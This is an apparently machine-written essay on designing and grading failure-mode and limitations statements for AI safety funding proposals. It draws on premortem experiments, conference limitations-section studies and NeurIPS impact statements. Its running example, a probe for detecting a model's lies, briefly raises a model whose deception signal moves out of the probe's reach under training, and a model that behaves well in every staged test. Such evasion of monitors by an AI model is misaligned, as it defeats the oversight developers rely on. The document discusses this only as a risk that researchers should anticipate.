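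The largest set of experiments on premortems is also the least favourable to them. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's poster *Problems with Premortems* reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the main studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. The researchers paid participants according to their results in all but the health study.

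Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that it had turned out badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined that it had gone well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing the prediction.

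The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. They also did no more than the others to improve their results.

Some of this blame may have been accurate. A person predicting a basketball game can't control injuries, so "my team's best player got hurt" is a good explanation for a wrong prediction. People who set their own health goals are harder to excuse. The participants were also working alone on personal tasks, whereas Klein designed the method for teams that have a plan to revise. The work appeared in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), but no full paper seems to have followed, and a poster leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the measurements. Still, the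 sample is far larger than in the other experiments, and these studies are among the few that measured whether people did anything afterwards.

Researchers who do a premortem on a safety proposal could likewise favor causes that don't reflect badly on them. They might write that AI capabilities advanced faster than anyone expected, or that companies were unwilling to adopt the method. Both could happen. If the scheme also gives points for the list, authors have a second reason to prefer such causes.

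Some outside causes are part of a real failure mode, so banning them all would be a mistake. For example, the probe's author does not control whether a developer trains against the probe, but did recommend penalising flagged answers and could withdraw that recommendation. For each outside cause, a facilitator could ask which of the team's own choices left the proposal exposed to it. If the cause is "capabilities advanced faster than expected", the answer might be that the team tested the probe only on small models. Nobody seems to have tested whether this question corrects the bias.

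### From the list to the plan

Teams can also find the right problems and not act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team identified 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. A main concern was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams proposed solutions to problems like this, but few revised their plans to make the game simpler.

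The psychologist Daniel Kahneman admired the premortem, but he guessed that holding one on a plan about to be adopted would usually lead people to tweak the plan rather than abandon it (quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem*, 2017). Tweaks are enough for most business plans, but a safety proposal sometimes has a failure mode that is a reason to drop it, and a premortem held after the author has applied for funding may come too late for that.

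An experiment with army cadets gives more reason for optimism. Fifty-two cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that premortems improve the work itself. But the cadets could apply their ideas within minutes and quickly see whether they had helped. A safety researcher may wait months for a result and may never learn whether the method would work on a more capable model.

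A scheme can encourage authors to act on the failures they list by asking what they changed because of the premortem. In the probe example, an author might answer, "we added a run that trains the model against the probe," and a grader can check the research plan for that run. An author who changed nothing should explain why the risk is worth taking.

### Authors who work alone

Many applicants to fellowships and competitions have no team. In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a premortem either alone or in a group and found no significant difference in their confidence in the plan afterwards. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and confidence is not the main concern. In the 82-person experiment, groups came up with more solutions than individuals. Doing the premortem with even one colleague who knows something different about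 the problem is probably worth an hour of that person's time.

Some authors will instead ask a language model how their proposal could fail. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the model's first answer. A crux here is a factual question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same game disagree and which could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, the researchers asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, then had it forecast the game nine times and compared the forecasts in pairs to see where they disagreed.

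The researchers grouped different wordings of the same question, then checked how many groups contained both a crux the model had predicted and one its forecasts had revealed. Only 13.4 per cent did, compared with 39.2 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random, so the model's predictions matched its own reasoning less often than expected by chance. The gap was similar for 15 forecasting questions on other topics, and it remained when the researchers asked for more specific cruxes.

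This suggests that the author could have a model argue from scratch, a dozen times, about whether the probe would work, rather than asking it once how the probe could fail. The author could then look for the assumptions on which the arguments differ. One run might assume that the probed model represents all lies in the same way, and another that it does not. But Reber and colleagues mostly used small models, and they leave open whether the method extends to plans and reports, where there is no single number to disagree about. The questions on which the forecasts disagree also may not be the most important ones, and if every run shares the same false assumption, comparing the runs will not expose it.

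### Assigned critics and people who really disagree

Organisers could also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal, whatever that person thinks of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with authentic dissent, in which a person argues against the majority because they really disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their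 thoughts about the case. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

An earlier study by Nemeth's group had found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced when faced with authentic dissent or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Authentic dissent worked better than all three, so even a person who believed what they were saying had less effect when they had been assigned the role. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other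 Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

A graded statement resembles the assigned role in that everyone knows the author is criticising the proposal because the form requires it. Readers may therefore think less hard about the criticism than they would if it came from someone who meant it. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how dissent affected its audience, not whether the dissenter was right. A required statement could still correctly identify an important failure mode.

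In a premortem nobody has to pretend to disagree, because everyone assumes that the proposal has failed and tries to explain why. This may avoid some of the problems with devil's advocates, though none of these experiments compared a premortem with authentic dissent. Organisers can combine the two by inviting someone who doubts the proposal to the premortem. For the probe, that might be a researcher who thinks that no single direction in a model's activations corresponds to lying. Such people are usually not hard to find in AI safety.

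### Why grading the session would spoil it

Klein presents the premortem as a way of "making it safe for dissenters" to speak up. It relies on people giving reasons for failure that could embarrass them or their colleagues, and they are less likely to do that if a funder will read the list.

*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) draws on experience with US defence strategies to describe the benefits and risks of premortems. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and the two report that the team learned something new from every premortem. But they warn that opponents inside government could use the results against the plan, by telling the secretary of defence that an hour's work had turned up a dozen major problems. Somebody could also leak the list to the press or Congress, and participants might water down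 the plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran their premortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record".

Safety researchers face a version of each danger. A reviewer who compares one applicant's twelve failure modes with another's three may conclude that the proposal with the longer list is worse. A published list could also count against the author with the next funder. An author who loses points for every serious failure mode could narrow the proposal until little can go wrong, for example by promising only that a probe will detect lies that researchers instruct a model to tell. Such a probe would fail less often, but it would be of little use to a developer.

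Ungraded premortems also create incentives. McDermott (2023) recalls that, as a new graduate at Klein's company, she felt "pressure to say something insightful to show that I belonged" during a premortem he held. This pressure was fairly useful because her colleagues knew the project and could tell whether a point was good. A grader who knows less than the author is easier to impress with a point that only sounds insightful.

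People may also speak more freely if they know they will get a chance to fix the problems they raise. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI tools for detecting disease outbreaks. Small groups of experts proposed a useful capability, spent about an hour as attackers working out how to misuse it, and then planned how to introduce it safely. The organisers had explained all three sessions at the start, and observed that knowing about the last one helped participants discuss vulnerabilities candidly. This is the organisers' own impression of a single event, with no comparison group. The participants were also criticising a hypothetical tool they had just thought up, so they had much less to lose than an applicant whose salary depends on the answer.

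### An ungraded session, then a graded statement

Organisers who have the time should leave the premortem ungraded and score a separate statement that authors write afterwards. Nobody has tested this arrangement against a graded list, so this recommendation is based on how the method works and on what practitioners report.

Authors would hold the premortem before they submit the proposal. They would invite a colleague from outside the project and, if possible, someone who doubts the idea. No grader would attend, and the authors would keep the notes private. They would then have at least a few days to revise the plan. After that, they would write a statement covering the few failure modes that bear most directly on their main claim and what they changed in response. Graders would see only this statement and would need criteria that give no credit for length.

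Authors can still leave the worst failure mode in their private notes, but they could also have left it out of a graded list, and without the session some of them would never have found it. The session may also make hiding it a little riskier, because other people now know about the weakness. Organisers should not require participants to report what they heard, because authors would then invite only their friends or say less.

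A competition with hundreds of entrants who work alone may not be able to hold a premortem session, but its form can still use the same wording. Instead of asking for "risks", the form could ask entrants to assume that they finished the work, that a developer relied on it for a year and that it did not make the system safer, and then to explain why. Because the question assumes the work was finished, entrants could no longer answer that they might run out of computing time. But they would know their answers were being scored, so they would not have the safety to voice doubts that Klein considered essential.

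## What happens when limitations statements are compulsory

Organisers have to decide whether authors must write down some failure modes or whether this is optional. Several conferences have tried similar requirements. ACL and EMNLP, two language-processing conferences, made a limitations section compulsory in 2022 and 2023. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required authors to describe the effects of their work on society, but it dropped the rule a year later.

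Thousands of authors have written limitations statements under these rules, and their statements give a fairly good picture of what people write when required to. But they were describing finished research, and nobody graded the statements or paid for good ones. For these reasons, and because the studies below cover only accepted papers, the results may apply only partly to untested safety proposals.

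### The rule at ACL and EMNLP

EMNLP began requiring a limitations section in 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. That December, ACL Rolling Review, the shared submission system for the field's main conferences, adopted the same policy. The section comes after the conclusion, where ACL Rolling Review allows unlimited extra space, so admitting a weakness takes no room away from the results.

In its checklist, ACL Rolling Review also tells authors to point out strong assumptions, and to consider how these might be violated in practice and what would follow. It asks them to reflect on the scope of their claims, and gives the example of a speech-to-text system that can't reliably caption online lectures because it fails on technical jargon. This is close to a failure mode, since it includes both the condition and what goes wrong. The checklist covers harmful uses in a separate question, which makes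 it harder for authors to respond with a remark about misuse when asked whether their method works.

The organisers acknowledge that authors may fear being rejected for an honest answer, but say it might be worse if reviewers discovered the limitation themselves. They promise to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. ACL (2023) also reminded its reviewers that every work has limitations.

ACL and EMNLP authors had space, guidance and some protection for their limitations statements. A funder who just adds one compulsory box to an application form offers much less and will probably get worse answers.

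### Coding 16,067 limitations sections

In *What Limits Us?*, Tawan Thaeprasit and colleagues analysed 16,067 limitations sections from papers that ACL and EMNLP published between 2020 and 2025. Language models did most of the reading:

1. One model split each section into sentences or clauses.
2. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each piece from a list of codes, which are short names for kinds of content, such as "data scarcity". It had definitions and worked examples to follow, and it had to explain its reasoning before choosing.
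3. When nothing on the list fitted, the model could propose a new code. It then grouped similar proposals, and the researchers decided whether to add each group to the list, merge it into another code or drop it.

They went through these steps four times, first for 2020 to 2022 together and then for each later year. The list grew from 18 to 40 kinds of limitation and from 7 to 10 kinds of other content, such as future work.

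The researchers checked the model's labels by coding the sections of 150 papers by hand. About 83 per cent of the model's labels were correct, and it found about 81 per cent of the labels it should have assigned. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.644 among the people and 0.647 with the model added as an extra coder. The people disagreed with each other quite often, and the model disagreed with them about as much.

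Some codes were much easier to apply than others:

| Code | Agreement among people | Agreement between the model and the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Future work | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Scope limitation | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Strong reported performance | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Methodological constraints | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The two columns use different standards, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Findings about future work are fairly reliable, but those about methodological constraints, meaning restrictions built into a method's design or assumptions, are much less so because the researchers often disagreed about what counted. This is unfortunate because methodological constraints are the code in the table closest to a failure mode.

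### Nearly everyone complied

Before limitations sections became compulsory, fewer than 10 per cent of papers had one. The share rose to 97.8 per cent at EMNLP 2022 and 98.9 per cent at ACL 2023, and reached 100 per cent at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, 95 had no separate section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

In 2025, 90 papers, or 1.4 per cent, included the required section but the model found no limitation in it. The researchers read these sections and found some that mentioned a weakness only as a plan, such as by saying that going beyond two particular settings "remains an area for future exploration". Only 13 papers that year broke the rule by leaving the section out.

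A researcher who built a lie-detecting probe could fill in a compulsory limitations box by writing "in future work we will train a model against the probe". Readers would learn about a planned experiment, but not that the probe might stop working if a developer trained a model against it. An organiser who only checked that the box contained text would accept the answer.

### More kinds of limitation in the same space

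Authors now mention more kinds of limitation than they did in 2020, but their sections are no longer than before:

| Year | ACL: median words | ACL: average kinds of limitation | EMNLP: median words | EMNLP: average kinds of limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 142 | 1.63 | 153 | 1.90 |
| 2021 | 191 | 2.44 | 151 | 1.70 |
| 2022 | 172 | 2.47 | 138 | 2.49 |
| 2023 | 138 | 2.89 | 146 | 2.89 |
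| 2024 | 139 | 2.91 | 150 | 2.93 |
| 2025 | 139 | 2.89 | 139 | 3.02 |

Thaeprasit and colleagues describe this as a more concise and multifaceted way of reporting, but it also leaves less room for each kind of limitation. A 139-word section that covers three kinds has about 46 words for each, and some of those words go to future work and good results. The longer statement about the probe takes 67 words to describe one failure mode, including a mechanism, a sign that readers could look for and a probability.

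The rise is less certain than the averages make it look. In 2020 and 2021, authors wrote fewer than 100 limitations sections a year, all voluntarily. The model also had a list of only 18 kinds of limitation when it labelled the sections from 2020 to 2022, but 37 by the time it reached 2023. It could propose new kinds in the first round, but in the test on hand-coded papers it recognised only 61 per cent of the new kinds people had identified and put most of the others under existing codes. It may therefore have counted too few kinds in the early sections. The list has been nearly stable since 2023, and the average has hardly moved in that time.

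The content of the sections changed more clearly. In 2020, about 30 per cent contained a scope limitation, meaning something the authors had deliberately left out, such as other languages or larger models. By 2025, more than 65 per cent did. Methodological constraints became less common after peaking in 2021, and scope limitations overtook them around EMNLP 2022, when the requirement began.

The hedging hypothesis would predict something like this. Every study leaves something out, so authors can admit an omission without suggesting they made a mistake, but admitting a constraint in the method may count against the main idea. However, the figures for methodological constraints depend on a code that people applied inconsistently, and the early figures come from few papers.

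Scope limitations can also be serious. The fastest-growing type concerned model size, which appeared in 11 per cent of limitations sections in 2022 and 17.5 per cent in 2025. Authors typically wrote that they had tested certain models and that the findings might not hold for larger ones. This hardly matters in a paper about small models, but it could be the most important sentence in an application for a safety proposal that developers are supposed to use on the most capable systems.

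A compulsory limitations statement can give the limits of the evidence without explaining why the proposal might fail beyond them. If a researcher who built a probe to detect a model's lies wrote "we tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters", a funder would not know why a larger model might be different. The researcher could add that a larger model may represent different kinds of lies in different ways, so a probe fitted to one kind would miss the others. The funder could then pay for a test of that possibility.

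Authors in different research areas reported broadly similar limitations. The researchers compared 29 areas on all 40 kinds of limitation, and only 32 of the 1,160 combinations differed significantly from the average. Testing so many combinations requires a strict threshold, which hides smaller differences, but when the researchers tried to group the areas by their limitations, about 88 per cent of the papers also fell into a single cluster. The exceptions made sense, such as summarisation researchers mentioning their reliance on automatic scores about three times as often as expected.

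Authors might make similar admissions because they have learned which ones are safe, which would fit the hedging hypothesis. They might also do so because most people in the field use the same models and datasets and so have the same problems. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring whether the sections became more alike after the rule, which the researchers did not do.

### Good results before a limitation, future work after it

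Authors often put something reassuring next to a weakness. Here is an invented example: "Our method outperforms every alternative we tried. It is slow on long documents. We leave a faster version to future work." To find patterns like this, the researchers recorded which passages came directly before and after each limitation.

Of the non-limitation passages that followed a limitation, 40.2 per cent described future work, which the researchers call a "soft landing". Of the non-limitation passages directly before a limitation, 17.5 per cent described strong results, which they call a "preemptive buffer".

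These percentages need a comparison, because three-quarters of all sections mention future work somewhere and it will often follow a limitation by accident. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the passages within each section 2,000 times and counted again:

| Pattern | Actual share | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Future work directly after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Strong results directly before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |
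| Strong results directly after a limitation | 4.5% | 11.8% |

Future work therefore follows limitations mostly because authors write about it so much. Authors also put strong results before a weakness far more often than after it, which is a more distinctive pattern. The tendency was stronger when the weakness was performing worse than other methods or people. Strong results came directly before 23.3 per cent of these admissions, compared with 9.1 per cent after shuffling.

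Authors may have innocent reasons for this order. They usually have to state a result before they can explain where it stops applying, and readers may want to know what comes next. Thaeprasit and colleagues accept that the order of passages cannot confirm what authors intended. Reviewers should therefore not mark an author down just for following a weakness with a plan. They should check whether the weakness would still be clear without the plan.

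More usefully, some authors followed a limitation by describing what they had already done about it. These descriptions made up 8.2 per cent of the non-limitation passages after a limitation, compared with 6.3 per cent after shuffling. They were especially common when authors worried that a model might have seen the test questions during training, following that admission 24.1 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. These figures include failed attempts, which can be as informative as successful ones.

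### Did the rule change what authors wrote?

The number of limitations sections jumped suddenly when the rule began, so the rule almost certainly caused the increase. Its effect on their content is harder to judge. The researchers warn that they cannot say whether the rule caused scope limitations to replace methodological constraints, because their field was also rapidly adopting large language models at the time. That alone could explain many of the new scope limitations, since testing every large model is expensive.

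The compulsory rule also changed who wrote limitations sections. People who volunteered one in 2020 may have had something particular to say, while authors in 2025 had to write one regardless. If volunteers tended to admit more serious weaknesses, the average admission would become less serious under the rule even if every volunteer kept writing as before.

On a more charitable reading, readers now learn about many more kinds of weakness. Before the rule, fewer than one paper in ten had a limitations section, and those sections averaged at most 2.5 kinds of limitation. That is fewer than 0.25 kinds per paper across all papers, compared with about three now. The real gain is smaller because authors could always mention limitations elsewhere in the paper, and the researchers did not count those. But a reader who wants to use a method on Turkish text can now check one section and may find that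 its authors tested it only on English.

The study cannot show whether authors disclosed the weaknesses that mattered most. The codes record the kind of weakness but not its severity, and the model read only the limitations section, so it could not compare the disclosed weaknesses with the rest of the paper.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement on its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. As at ACL, the statement did not count towards the page limit. The rule concerned effects on society rather than whether a method worked, but it is a useful example of a requirement with little guidance.

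*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers assured authors they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but also warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that a frank statement would bring no benefit and might attract an ethics review.

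The organisers also let authors opt out if they saw no foreseeable consequences, and gave them a sentence for saying so. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers and judged that 185 authors or teams, about 10 per cent, had opted out. The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for applications. The organisers should have wanted roughly this pattern, since an abstract proof often has no obvious use. Three-quarters of the theory papers included at least some discussion, even though NeurIPS had made it optional for very theoretical work.

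The median statement was 138 words long, almost exactly the length that ACL and EMNLP authors later settled on. The questions were different and neither conference set a maximum length, so authors may treat a compulsory statement as a request for one paragraph. In a small survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, a large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half less than one.

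The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the team included people whose main contribution was this analysis. A requirement can therefore give conscientious authors room to do serious work while most others write a paragraph, and a designer who looked only at the average statement would miss this benefit.

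Authors also tended to emphasise benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative" per statement, along with 1.3 related to "strength" and 0.6 related to "limitation". They call these counts a crude proxy, because an author who mentions uses in healthcare is probably describing a benefit even without using a positive word.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Some described only benefits, while others described mainly benefits and added a brief warning near the end. For example, after describing the positive effects of their method, Zhou and colleagues noted that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Like the admission "may not generalise", this may well be true, but it would be equally true of almost any other paper on reinforcement learning,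 a way of training AI systems by rewarding good results.

Other authors were more specific. Mate and colleagues had developed an algorithm that helps community health workers plan their work. They warned that it could plan for thousands of cases at once, which might encourage health services to replace those workers with automated calls or texts. They also pointed out that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation. Readers who ran a health programme could act on both warnings. The study doesn't report how often authors were this specific, so we don't know whether specific or generic warnings were typical.

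The timing may have contributed to weak answers. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote their statements near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. By then it was too late to change the project. Organisers who collect statements on safety proposals before the work begins have an advantage, because researchers can still change their plans.

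Ashurst and colleagues also blame the incentives. Nobody required the statements to meet a standard of quality, and authors had little reason to do more than the minimum. They add that some authors closely followed the template's four bullet points, while others misunderstood what NeurIPS wanted. Guidance affects what people write, so a poor template could make thousands of statements worse in the same way.

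### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist because, according to its organisers, authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. They could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could also use for more results.

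The NeurIPS checklist encouraged authors to describe the limitations of their research, but Smith and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such discussion was still uncommon in machine learning. At about that time, the share of ACL and EMNLP papers with a limitations section rose from less than 10 per cent to almost all. The comparison is not controlled, since the conferences attract different papers and a NeurIPS author might discuss limitations without giving them a heading. Still, a compulsory section seems to work better than encouragement for getting every author to write something that readers can find.

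A checklist takes less time to complete than a written statement and is easier to check. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a language model that the organisers of NeurIPS 2024 offered authors to check their answers. But a funder who sees a "yes" learns only that the author discussed a limitation, possibly in one vague sentence.

NeurIPS still uses a checklist and does not require a section on broader impacts. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harm. It also asks reviewers to check for missing critical points and tell the authors about them. In separate guidelines for judging papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to assess quality partly by whether authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses.

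Honesty therefore counts towards the assessment, but neither document specifies how much. A reviewer could give a candid author the benefit of the doubt or ignore the instruction altogether. A safety funder that wants to reward candour should decide in advance how much weight to give it and tell applicants.

### Journals in medicine

*BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of how often medical papers mention limitations. In 2007 John Ioannidis found that only 17 per cent of articles in leading journals mentioned any, and only 1 per cent did so in the abstract. In 2012 Milo Puhan and colleagues reported that 27 per cent of biomedical papers mentioned none.

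The share is unlikely to have risen from 17 to 73 per cent in five years. The two studies probably looked at different kinds of journals or differed on what counted as mentioning a limitation, so they are poor evidence of a trend. But both figures are well below the 98 or 99 per cent that ACL and EMNLP reached within a year. Ioannidis also found that few journals required authors to discuss limitations.

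Al Azher and colleagues add that authors required to acknowledge limitations sometimes give generic or irrelevant ones. They cite an earlier article for this and did not measure how often it happens. The 1 per cent figure for abstracts suggests that organisers could easily ask applicants to state the most serious failure mode in the summary, next to the main claim, because many reviewers and funders read the summary first.

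### Deciding whether to require a statement

For most AI safety fellowships and funders, a compulsory statement is probably better than an optional one. Few ACL and EMNLP authors included a limitations section when it was optional. Points or money might persuade more people to write one, but authors who had found a serious problem could still skip it, and reviewers couldn't tell them apart from authors who had never looked. If 100 applicants each spent two hours on a short statement, the total would be 200 hours, which is modest if the statements affect who gets a large grant.

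If an organisation requires limitations statements but doesn't read them, applicants will soon realise that a generic paragraph is enough. An organisation that has no time to read them should leave the statement optional or ask for one only from shortlisted applicants.

The conferences' experience also suggests some ways to design the form:

- **Ask about failure separately from scope.** One question could cover what the author has not tested, and the other could be the premortem question, which assumes that the work was finished and did not help. An author could then no longer fill the whole statement with languages or model sizes.
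- **Give future work its own box.** The author would have to state the weakness before describing a plan to study it.
- **Ask for a reason when an author sees no failure mode.** NeurIPS gave authors a ready-made sentence, and some of them copied it. If the author of a theoretical proposal has to explain why it could not fail, they will at least have to name the assumptions it depends on.
- **Limit the number of failure modes.** If authors write about 140 words whatever the question, a form that asks for one or two failure modes leaves room to explain them.

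Organisers should also show applicants an example of a good answer, which some NeurIPS authors said they would have liked. The example should come from a different kind of project, because applicants may copy its content as well as its level of detail. For example, if they expect proposals about probes, organisers could use a failure mode from a proposal on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

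These changes would make a vague answer easier to spot, but someone still has to read it and decide how much it is worth.

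## Writing a rubric that tells a failure mode from a hedge

Graders can check whether an author has explained how a failure would happen and what people would notice if it did, even though they can't see what the author has left out.

### Six things a grader can check

1. Does the author explain how the failure would happen?
2. Does the author say under what conditions it would happen?
3. Would the failure undermine the proposal's main claim?
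4. Does the author say what people would observe?
5. Does the author give a probability?
6. Does the author say what they changed because of the failure mode, or what they would do if they saw the sign?

Nobody seems to have published a rubric for safety proposals that uses all six criteria. Existing rubrics and advice on reporting limitations support the criteria on mechanism, conditions, threat and response. The case for asking about a sign and a probability rests mostly on reasoning.

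The most detailed model is a rubric for critiques of short arguments on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) used it to rate 951 critiques on several scales from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the original argument would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the total damage. The critiques addressed arguments from books, blogs and other sources, but an author describing a failure mode is critiquing their own proposal in much the same way.

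An author who explains the mechanism gives readers something to argue with. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a critique that says only that a position "does not justify its claims" should generally score zero, while one that gives reasons why a claim is false scores much higher. Raters also give "X is wrong" and "X may be wrong" the same strength score if the reasons are the same, so cautious wording doesn't affect that score.

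Stating the conditions under which a proposal would fail lets readers judge whether the failure applies to them. ACL Rolling Review already asks authors, in its checklist, how their assumptions might fail in practice. "Other models or settings" doesn't count as a condition because it covers everything outside the experiment.

The third criterion excludes harmless admissions, which are common. The Embassy of Good Science's *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* reports that none of the 400 journal articles in John Ioannidis's study mentioned a limitation that affected its conclusions. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar criterion, counting something as a limitation only if it affects how valid, general or reliable the findings are.

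An observable sign lets someone other than the author discover the failure. The nearest precedent is a question in the MATS rubric about whether a project's outputs will provide enough information to judge its success. But in safety research, some of the worst failures might have no visible sign, such as when a model behaves well in every test researchers can stage. An author who explains why nobody would notice the failure should get full credit, because a funder then knows not to rely on reassuring test results.

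A probability matters because a failure with a 2 per cent chance calls for a different decision from one with a 70 per cent chance. Graders should give credit for any probability, high or low, attached to an event that someone could later check, because they can't yet know whether the number is accurate.

The last criterion separates authors who have thought about a weakness from those who have only written it down. Science News' *Scientists should report results with intellectual humility. Here's how* quotes Hoekstra and Vazire, who argue that owning limitations includes "accepting their consequences". *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) has a stricter rule for papers, which requires authors to change the design or the claim when the central claim lacks evidence it needs, rather than leave the problem to future research. A safety proposal is mostly future research, so a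 planned test should count if it is part of the work the funder would pay for and the author says what they would do with the result.

### Grading three statements

Suppose three researchers propose the same lie-detecting probe, and their main claim is that developers can use it to catch a model's lies and train them away. One writes only that the probe "may not generalise to other models or settings". Another describes how training could move the signal to where the probe can't read it, what the team would see, and a 40 per cent chance of this happening. The third lists eight weaknesses:

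- The questions were all in English.
- The team used one random seed.
- The prompts were short.
- One person checked the labels.
- The team did not measure running costs.
- The team tried only a few learning rates.
- The questions came from one quiz website.
- The code is not yet tidy enough to publish.

If each listed limitation earns a point, the third researcher gets eight points and the other two get one each, even though the third's statement helps the organisers least.

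Suppose graders score only the most serious failure mode. They give 0, 1 or 2 points each for mechanism, conditions, sign, probability and response, then multiply the total by 0 if the main claim would survive the failure, 0.5 if the author would have to narrow it, and 1 if it would collapse. Three levels of threat are probably enough, since Cooper and colleagues found strength hard to rate precisely in the middle of the scale but fairly clear near the ends.

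| | "May not generalise" | Signal moves | Eight weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Observable sign | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Threat to the main claim | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| **Score out of 10** | **0** | **8** | **1** |
| Score at one point per limitation | 1 | 1 | 8 |

For the third researcher, the grader chose the English-only questions, which at least let a developer know when to be careful. The researcher with the best statement loses two points because they never say what they would do if the number of flags fell but the number of lies did not. They could get full marks by adding, "If that happens, we will stop recommending that developers penalise flagged answers." A lenient grader might already give them one point for mentioning a planned training run.

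"May not generalise" gets the highest multiplier, since a probe that worked nowhere else would be useless to developers. Another grader might choose 0.5, but the score would still be zero. Cooper and colleagues had similar trouble deciding whether a critique was central but weak or strong but minor, so they compared only the product of centrality and strength.

Multiplying also avoids rewarding researchers for a precise account of something unimportant. Suppose a fourth researcher writes that the probe will slow the model by 3 per cent in long conversations because it reads every word. They say response times will show this, put the chance at 90 per cent, and plan to switch to reading every tenth word if it happens. They earn all ten points, but their score is zero because the main claim would survive the slowdown. If graders instead added the threat score, worth at most two points, this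 researcher would have 10 out of 12, the same as the one who warned that the signal could move.

### Whether to cap the list and ask for the worst failure first

A cap on the number of items helps even if graders score only the most serious one, because graders make mistakes and a long list gives them more chances to make one. Suppose a grader has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a trivial weakness for a serious one. An author who lists one trivial weakness then has a 10 per cent chance of undeserved credit, while one who lists eight has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent.

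It would be sensible to let authors list up to two failure modes, worst first, and to score only the first. They could list other limitations in an unscored appendix for readers who need them. Hoekstra and Vazire also want scientists to present the limitations of their work prominently, although they were writing about published results.

Listing the worst weakness first makes the author decide which one matters most, instead of leaving that to a grader who knows less about the proposal. It also puts the author on record, so if a critic later finds that the second item was obviously worse, the organisers can ask why it came second.

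A rubric that asks for a sign of each failure mode and a way to test for it may lead researchers to put the one that is easiest to write up first. A doubt about whether models have anything like a belief they could lie about is harder to fit into this format than a signal that moves during training, but it may be more serious. Graders should therefore accept a reasoned "we don't know how to detect this" when the rubric asks for a sign.

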